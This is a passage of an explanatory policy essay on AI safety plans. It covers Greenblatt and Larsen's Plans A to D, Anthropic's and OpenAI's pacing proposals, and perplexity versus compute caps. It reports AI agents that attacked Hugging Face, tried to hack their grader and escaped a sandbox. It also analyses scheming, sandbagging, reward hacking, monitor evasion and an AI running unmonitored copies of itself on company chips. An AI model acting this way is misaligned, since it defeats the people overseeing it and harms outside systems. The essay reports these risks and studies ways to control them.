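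The stages depend on what AI can do, so they could come early or late. The plan ends when Magma's human researchers are obsolete, when the leading developers pause together for about four months or more, or when Magma willingly lets others overtake it. The plan therefore needs one careful company, and Clymer hopes for more political will without counting on it.

Magma should get more compute, since aggressive scaling takes a lot of it. The reasoning seems to be that a developer far behind the frontier has neither the best models for safety research nor a lead that would give it time to do that research. But every developer that considers itself responsible can reason the same way, and if they all scaled aggressively, they would all have less time to prepare.

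Another worry about handing over the research is that a model might do good safety work for months because it is waiting for the chance to build its own successor. The reply in a discussion of this under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer's follow-up, was that nobody knows, but that detecting such a plan looks tractable. A model that intends to behave during six-month tasks and defect later has to think about this plan at some point, and its developer might detect that thought.

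### What must be true for safety research to keep up

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have drafted a much more detailed version. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises the draft, which they call rough working notes. They assume a careful company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and will give up much of that lead for safety, a situation they call Plan C.

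The company first prepares, until AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. From then on, it has its models do as much safety research as it can control. Once the models are capable enough, in principle, to do all the remaining work, it stops making them more capable and uses the pause to make them trustworthy. Finally, it hands over to the AI systems, which build and align their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions.

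The pause matters because Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than capability research. Safety questions are more confused and the answers are harder to check. In one of his estimates, if AI speeds up capability research by a factor of x, it speeds up safety research by

x^0.6

When capability research runs 3 times as fast, safety research runs 3^0.6, or about 1.9, times as fast. When capability research runs 15 times as fast, safety research runs about 5.1 times as fast. More capable models therefore speed up safety research but leave it further behind capability research, unless the company stops using them to improve capabilities.

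A developer with a six-month lead that keeps one month in reserve could pause for five months. At 5.1 times the normal speed, it would get

5 × 5.1 ≈ 25 months

of safety research at today's pace. That is useful, though it is a long way from Hobbhahn's hundred years in one. To make safety research 100 times as fast, the same formula would require AI to speed up capability research by

100^(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 2,150

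times. Nobody should trust the formula that far, and the models available during the pause might well be faster than 15 times. But Greenblatt expects safety research to lag even further behind at higher levels, so Hobbhahn's figure looks very optimistic for a pause of a few months.

The developer must also be able to control its models until handover. Greenblatt and Larsen define two capability thresholds: the lowest at which AI could take over all the work, and the highest at which control still works. If control stops working before AI can take over the work, the developer must rely in the meantime on models it can neither control nor yet trust. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of this risk to leave more time to prepare the handover.

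Then the models must be good at research that people can't easily check. The roadmap suggests testing this by asking them to rediscover results that researchers have kept unpublished, or to propose ideas using only what was known in 2005, then checking whether the ideas turn out to be right. These tests work only if the models are trying to do well. A scheming model could do badly on purpose, or do well in the test and sabotage the real work, so the developer has to rule out scheming separately. The main hope is to create models that scheme in known ways and find out which methods catch or prevent it. Those methods may not work on a model that came to scheme without anyone intending it.

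After the handover, each generation of AI has to leave the next one better aligned and wiser. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference". If it holds, the first models don't have to be perfect, because they will correct their own faults and those of their successors. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. He would hand over to models only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker models are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Models no cleverer than the best human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast.

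Staying in the basin takes effort that a careless rival doesn't spend. Greenblatt calls this a tax and measures it against the effort that goes into capabilities. If the tax is t and the capability research alone would take T months, then on a fixed stock of chips the careful developer needs

lead + time bought along the way ≥ t × T

where "time bought" means any delay to rivals that the AI systems can arrange, for example through a deal. With T at six months (invented) and a tax of 50 percent, the developer needs three months. Greenblatt says the tax could be negligible or could reach ten times the capability effort, which here would mean five years. He nevertheless thinks that well-prepared systems would have more than a 90 percent chance of managing with a lead of about one month. In this example, that would require a tax of about 17 percent or less, or a lot of time bought. So his optimism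 applies mainly to what happens after a good handover, and a company in a hurry may not manage one.

### How political will changes the part played by compute

In October 2025, Greenblatt sorted the options into Plans A, B, C and D by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment. The 2026 version adds Plan S, a complete shutdown. It is part of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which he wrote with Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and three others.

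| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Part played by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to slow down | About a decade | Both governments track and inspect nearly all AI chips |
| B | The US government tries to hold back China, without a deal | As long as it can delay its rivals | Rivals' data centres are possible targets |
| C | One leading company will spend its lead on safety | Up to 12 months | A resource for research, which the company must guard from its own models |
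| D | Nobody in charge will slow down much | Almost none | Whatever the company gives its safety team |

In the Plan A scenario, the US and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones using customer records and the size of the data centres. They move the chips to licensed sites that each side can inspect, with monitoring equipment that would take another year or two to develop. They also agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together.

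In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at models about as capable as the cleverest people, keep them in guarded data centres, and put billions of copies to work on alignment. The mechanism is the same as in Plan C, but with years instead of months to use it. The ceiling is on capabilities, not compute, but compute is still clearly primary by the test from the opening section. Without control of the chips, neither government could tell whether the other was keeping to the ceiling, and the deal would collapse. Each country could also destroy the other's AI chips if the deal collapsed.

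Plan B still involves the government, but without the agreement. The US gains time by sabotaging rival projects, so compute matters as a target. The roadmap mentions missiles and drones aimed at data centres as ways to extend a lead. It calls such weapons obviously dangerous, partly because a misaligned AI might take them over.

In Plan C, the leading company has no authority over anyone else's chips. Its pause applies only to its own models and doesn't depend on any rules about compute. Compute still matters in several smaller ways. Safety research needs some, though Greenblatt and Larsen expect it to benefit more from extra labour, relative to compute, than capability research does. A misaligned model would also have the most to gain from controlling the company's own data centres, since whoever runs them can shape the next model. In the interview *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take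 over*, Greenblatt describes how an AI that writes much of a company's code might run unmonitored copies of itself on the company's chips. AI control therefore includes protecting the company's compute from its own models.

Under Plan D, the company does not even pause, and it trains more capable models whether or not its safety team is ready. The team's best option may be to wait for models good enough to help it quickly prepare a handover. The company's managers decide how much compute the team gets, and OpenAI reportedly did not give its Superalignment team all the compute it had promised.

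Greenblatt helped write both Plan A, which depends most on compute, and Plan C, in which compute hardly matters. The two are consistent because only governments can control chips that belong to other people. When governments won't do so, a planner has to work with what one company controls, which is its models, staff and data centres. Plan C takes this lack of political will as given, but Greenblatt and his co-authors would much prefer Plan A.

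The assumption could change while the plan is running. Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to use its AI systems to buy time, including by designing better ways to verify how chips are used. They also want it to publish the evidence if it catches a model scheming, and to use that evidence to argue for Plan A. A company that starts out treating compute as a minor matter could therefore help make it the main one. But they warn that governments may remain unconvinced even after seeing the evidence, and say the company should prepare to keep working with models it has repeatedly caught misbehaving.

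### Objections to the ladder

The obvious objection to Plan A is that it won't happen. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* reports that its authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance and Plan D 25 to 50 percent. Greenblatt agrees that Plan A is unlikely but thinks it is worth pushing for, because even a partial or badly executed version would help. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would help a lot even without the rest. Hobbhahn, who had assumed in 2025 that there would be no treaty, at first felt that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a collection by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that he then decided that the problem is simply very hard and that Plan A is the best plan so far.

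Others ask why the two governments should only slow AI development rather than halt it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who favours a shutdown, thinks that people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He suspects that the honest answer is that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that few people would listen to it. This objection applies to every plan that relies on AI to do the research, including Plan C. But he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down.

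The AI Futures Project replies that a shutdown would be unstable. Alexander gives the reasons: treaties break down, chips and algorithms keep improving, and some chips would stay hidden. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. To do what the whole stock could do at the start, the hidden chips would need algorithms

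1 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 67

times as efficient. If efficiency doubled every eight months, the recent rate that Google DeepMind's agenda cites, this would take about four years. Matching the starting point would not be enough for a decisive advantage, because the open projects would have moved on. Still, the decade looks safe only if the deal also slows the improvement of algorithms.

Plan C states that its most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, and presents itself only as the best use of limited time. The leading company could instead stop and let itself be overtaken, as Clymer's Magma might. The company could then put everything into safety research, offer the results to whoever builds the more powerful systems, and show governments that its warnings are sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen think this may look like the obviously right choice in hindsight, but they expect chief executives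 to refuse.

If American companies coordinated with each other, and China's progress came mainly from leaked American models and methods, the American companies could slow down while losing almost none of their lead. Poor security would make a slowdown easier in this case, but it would also mean that China gets every dangerous model soon after the American companies do.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow even Plan C. They guess that developers will make models more capable too quickly and hold on to formal control for too long, until people can no longer follow what the AI systems are doing. The handover would then happen without anyone having decided on it or checked whether the systems were ready.

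## Slowing development without limiting compute

Greenblatt and Larsen expected AI companies to make their models more capable too quickly. By autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning of much the same thing, and both companies had proposed ways for the industry to slow down. Their proposals limit how capable a model may become, or how soon a company may start using it, but not how much compute the company uses.

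### What pacing means

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A pause stops that growth for a while, and a compute cap restricts one of its causes. A company that paces can keep training new models, as long as it spends enough time making each one safe. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators need time to confirm that the company has done this.

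IFP calls the term "pacing" vague and notes that it could cover many different policies. A fixed wait between models and a ceiling on test scores would both count, but an inspector could verify the wait by checking dates and would need a reliable test to verify the ceiling.

### The calls for a slower pace

In November 2025, OpenAI's *ai progress and recommendations* said that the whole field might have to decide whether to slow down as it got closer to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, suggested that this point was near. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May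 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

These figures overstate how much faster the research was going. Lines of code measure quantity, and the speedup depends on how much the original program could be improved. Claude was already very good at carrying out research, but Anthropic also looked at whether it could choose what to do next, and it was still fairly weak at that. In 129 cases where a researcher had gone off course, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step 64 percent of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, judges preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

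Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it would expect to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic admitted that checking would be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and whoever secretly carried on could take the lead. One company could stop alone, but in Anthropic's view that would mostly change who is in front. The June essay doesn't propose a limit on compute, but proof that a rival had stopped training would probably have to come from its data centres, so compute would still matter for inspection.

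In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei took up the phrase in September, after two developments convinced him that Anthropic's existing precautions were not enough. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He has no sympathy for the pause that others proposed in 2023, but he thinks an extra year or two now, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

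Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult. (Competition law is the likely obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products resemble a cartel.) Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. The US would keep its export controls on China in the meantime.

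Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it committed to doing so. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the plan within hours. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang dissented, and the US government called it a hoax. The government's position then seems to have softened. Amodei reports that by November the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated embedded evaluators across the industry, and the US had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators.

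### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for federal legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The first three would require outside scrutiny. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. A government agency or a licensed evaluator would test the model, and embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices. The government could block training or internal use as well as release. That fills a gap in Anthropic's June proposal, which was unclear about unreleased models.

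The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The fifth principle would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security.

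Neither of these two principles would limit compute. Lifland (2026) quotes the description of the waiting period at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and compute does not appear in the passage. Lifland and Parekh both describe the fifth principle in terms of capabilities. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei on this point because he thinks caps on the compute used for AI research are more promising.

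Amodei addresses compute elsewhere in the essay, where he supports the three chip bills then before Congress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports them. He strongly agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass laws stricter than the federal law, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it complied with the federal law.

### What a waiting period would do

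Suppose the wait were the only delay, so that a model could produce its successor at once when the wait ended. A year would then have room for about

365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4

generations, each built with the help of the one before. At 60 days there could be 6. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days for its own models, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security work. That would allow 26 generations a year.

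The effect of the wait depends on how long a model takes to build. If a generation takes 180 days to build (all the building times here are invented), a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. A waiting period therefore has a good property for a speed limit, which is that it slows development little while people still do much of the research and slows it most if research suddenly speeds up.

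However, the wait doesn't limit how much better each generation is. If each had twice the effective compute of the last, four generations a year would still multiply effective compute by

2^4 = 16

which is more than the 11.3 times a year in Google DeepMind's agenda. If each had three times as much, the figure would be 81. A company that could use only four new models a year for research would also have good reason to make each of them as large an improvement as possible. It might instead make many improvements, each too small to count as "significantly greater". And during every wait its researchers could carry on with the previous model.

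Lifland's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The figures are medians from very wide distributions, and the model is the AI Futures Project's own. Lifland still thinks the idea is promising, but would make the wait longer.

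Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. The waits would then add

6 × 14 = 84 days

or 12 weeks in all. Anthropic's best defence is that this is a trial of a rule it wants the law to make several times stricter. It gives the company practice at keeping a new model away from capability research, which is harder than it sounds when Claude writes most of the code.

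### The delays that companies imposed on themselves

Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by six weeks, to January at the earliest. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and argued that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved, and had stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

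The training delay matters a lot commercially, but it probably slows AI progress very little. Lifland estimates that it pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he suspects his estimate is slightly low. Research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

Anthropic also has stronger models than the ones it sells. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of data that Anthropic published on 4 December, gives scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and an unreleased model from November scores 186.3, a bigger gap than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Withholding such a model prevents customers from misusing it, but Anthropic can still use it for research, except during the 14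 days.

OpenAI interrupted its work more abruptly. In September, after one of its AI agents got out of a sealed training environment, the company stopped both training and testing its strongest models. It said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It had already stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Halting training probably slows development more, per week, than postponing one run, but OpenAI was reacting to accidents and did not promise to do it again.

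### OpenAI's limit on capability

OpenAI would rather have all developers agree in advance on where to stop. In its statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each one. The proposal builds on OpenAI's June call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development, and adds a unit of measurement, capability relative to people.

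The unit is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it a week earlier. For each token in a text that the model has never seen, the evaluator notes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on that token is −ln p, which is small when the model expected the token and large when it didn't. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token:

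perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

For a text of four tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is

e^1.04 ≈ 2.8

On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

OpenAI reports the average loss as log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. That change seems small for such a large difference in ability, so a limit would need to be precise to the second decimal place.

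Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

There may not be long to agree. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. 机器之心 puts OpenAI's unreleased November model at 0.732. At the recent rate it would reach 0.70 after

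(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years

or about two and a half months. At the old rate it would have taken nearly a year and a half.

OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In a commentary, the education researcher Stephen Downes called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a common unit is useful even before anyone agrees on a number. But the 2023 proposal to cap yearly growth in capability still has no number or penalty three years later.

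### Perplexity compared with compute

Recent evidence has weakened the case for using training compute as a measure of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes post-training, suggests a 16- to 60-fold annual fall. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later at the slower rate, and between 1.7 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the faster rates.

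Anthropic has confirmed, according to 机器之心, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research. A cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, the figure in California's and New York's laws, would therefore have done very little to slow Anthropic this year.

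Perplexity does better than compute here because it falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or from better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that it is "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But it is measured before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything a model learns there, as some of OpenAI's older models show. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic replied to OpenAI by publishing its own loss figures and explaining why it would not base a limit on them alone.

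| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A limit on training compute can at least cover reinforcement learning, if the rule is written to include it.

Kaplan also worries that developers could get around such a limit. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could change the end of its training schedule or add a second training objective to make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. It could also train a smaller model with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that may be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward teaches a model to chase its score, and Anthropic has thousands of training environments where this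 could happen.

Kaplan's evidence is four Claude models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and Fable 5.2's lower score may partly reflect that it was also the model most aware of being tested. OpenAI worries that better pretraining could instead make models harder to monitor, by letting them do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan concedes this but hopes that monitors will improve along with the models. Nobody has enough evidence yet to say which effect is greater.

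Compute is clearly easier for outsiders to observe than a model's loss, because inspectors can find data centres and count chips. Outsiders learn a model's loss only if the developer publishes it, and developers guarded these figures closely until OpenAI published its own in November. OpenAI calculates the loss on private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement.

Nor can outsiders compare the published figures. By Anthropic's measurements, the first Claude, from 2023, had a loss of 0.313, while OpenAI gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a vastly better model. The test texts differ, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes “common limits” for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one developer's system divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's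 into 150, the average losses are

120 ÷ 100 = 1.2 and 120 ÷ 150 = 0.8

and only the second developer would appear to be near the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided everyone used the same secret text and kept it out of their training data. An embedded evaluator could run such a test. Without one, a limit on perplexity depends on the developer's word in a way that a limit on compute does not.

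Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination is harder to game but also harder to turn into one number that a rival or a court could enforce.

### Capping research compute instead

The AI Futures Project would still limit compute, but it would cap how much a company uses for AI research and development, including experiments, instead of the size of each training run. Kaplan's own account supports this approach. He writes that a run's total FLOP no longer measures capability, but that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

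Dean and Larsen's system for logging and auditing jobs could check such a cap. If a developer's total compute tripled every year (an invented rate), cutting the share for capability research from 64 percent to 20 percent would leave researchers with the compute they would otherwise have had

ln(64 ÷ 20) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.06 years

earlier. The developer would stay about a year behind its normal schedule for as long as the rule lasted. An auditor could check this without judging how capable or how safe any model was, though someone would still have to decide which jobs count as capability research. Such a plan could no longer treat compute as secondary, because the cap would do most of the slowing.

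Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time the world needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he doubts a purely domestic slowdown can be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles, which would fit into this plan as a first stage.

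### Who gains and who checks

Some critics see the calls for a slowdown as good business. Scientific American notes that Anthropic's June essay appeared days after the company confidentially filed to go public, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion. On this view, alarming statements draw regulators' attention to frontier AI while Anthropic keeps racing to build it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors.

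The timing is awkward, but the charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because it delays use of the best model, and it would not cover small developers. Retaining liability doesn't help Anthropic either. Agreements on pace among the leading companies would be much easier to abuse, and export controls handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A suspicious legislator could reasonably adopt the waiting period and insist that the government, not the companies, write any limits on the rate of progress.

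Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing down, argued in June that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should stop its own staff from using it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Otherwise, he argued, the frontier keeps advancing and the company's advantage over everyone else grows. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step towards what Howard asked for, but it restricts only research that makes models more capable, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and so have to wait.

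This strategy rests on Amodei's belief that a leading company that behaves responsibly will pull others up with it, in a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz doubts it, arguing that a company trying to lead also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field but thinks the tradeoff has been worthwhile. OpenAI followed Anthropic in accepting embedded evaluators, which is some evidence for his view.

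How much the evaluators can achieve is still uncertain. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to say when the company had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, which is much better than silent editing. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't form their own view without seeing the evidence. Checking a waiting period should be easier, because an evaluator would mainly need to know which model did which work and when.

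## The reasons for treating compute limits as peripheral

Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's limit on perplexity would both slow AI development while leaving each company free to use as many chips as it can buy. One reason for making compute secondary is technical, since training compute has become a poor predictor of what a model can do. The other reasons are broader and concern politics, research, timing, the harm done by delay and the abuse of power. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

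### Political obstacles and the countries that refuse

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. The most he thought possible was a "slight moderation", in which democracies deny chips to autocracies and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. Even that was proving difficult, and a binding limit on everyone's compute would be harder still, because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and modest regulation.

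Many people picture the US and China as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, doubts this, because winning a race is worth little if the winner's AI kills everyone. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence alone runs a 50 percent risk of human extinction. The risk is 60 percent if its rival gets there first and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose the country values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, a shared order at 0.75 and extinction at 0, and that each side is equally likely to win if both race (these values are invented). Its expected results are then:

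| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 0.9 × 0.75 ≈ 0.68 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Country races | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.35 |

The country does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is much more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it. Predictions can therefore be self-fulfilling, and a leader who keeps announcing that the other side will never stop makes it more likely that both will race.

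Carlsmith concedes that the calculation works only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk of racing alone at 5 percent, and the risk of going slowly at zero, would expect 0.95 from racing and 0.75 from restraint. Even two worried governments would need a way to check on each other. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find that no technology for verifying how a rival uses its chips is mature, and that perhaps 50 people are working on the problem.

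Some of the other obstacles may be smaller than they look. AI Impacts points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all warn of the danger while apparently giving in to the race, and asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause. By September 2026 all four had publicly backed pacing, though backing an essay requires little of them. O'Callahan (2026), a software engineer who supports pacing, argues that the Chinese government has as much interest as anyone in controlling AI, so we need not assume its statements about safety are insincere. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, which China would have to join. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing down American companies would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would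 be less capable.

The political argument is strong against a limit that one company or country adopts alone, but against a joint limit it is only a forecast of political will, which can change quickly. Amodei was asking for a coordinated slowdown eight months after calling a substantial one untenable, and by November he wanted speed limits in law, though he still calls a full stop infeasible. Governments can also take very expensive measures when they are frightened enough. Carlsmith borrows a comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

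### What safety researchers need

In February 2023, OpenAI said that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that safety and capabilities often had to advance together. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives two examples. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers developed along with the first AI assistants. Monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only when OpenAI had models that reasoned in writing. A compute limit that prevented those models would also have prevented the safety work.

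Amodei uses a version of this argument to explain why he changed his mind about timing. In September 2026, he wrote that slowing down made "little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong.

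If current models offer almost endless material for safety research, researchers could study them for years without a bigger model. The argument shows that they need capable models, which they now have, but it gives much less reason to keep scaling. It also somewhat underestimates the value of slowing down in 2023. Extra time then would have done little for alignment experiments, but people could have spent it on verification technology, which is still immature three years later. Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down now, and that reason applied in 2023 as well. New capabilities can also weaken safety tools, as has happened to the monitoring that Pachocki cites.

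The best reply is that future models may fail in ways that researchers can't discover by studying today's. Pachocki also says the strongest reason he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI, for example to secure infrastructure against attack. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The need for defense is a good reason for one company not to stop while others carry on, but a weaker reason to reject a limit on everyone. Under such a limit, defenders would face fewer new dangers, although criminals could still misuse existing models.

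Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of slowing down is to do alignment research, much of it with AI, so any limit would have to leave researchers enough compute and sufficiently capable models. A cap could apply to training new models and exempt safety work, but inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

### The compute overhang

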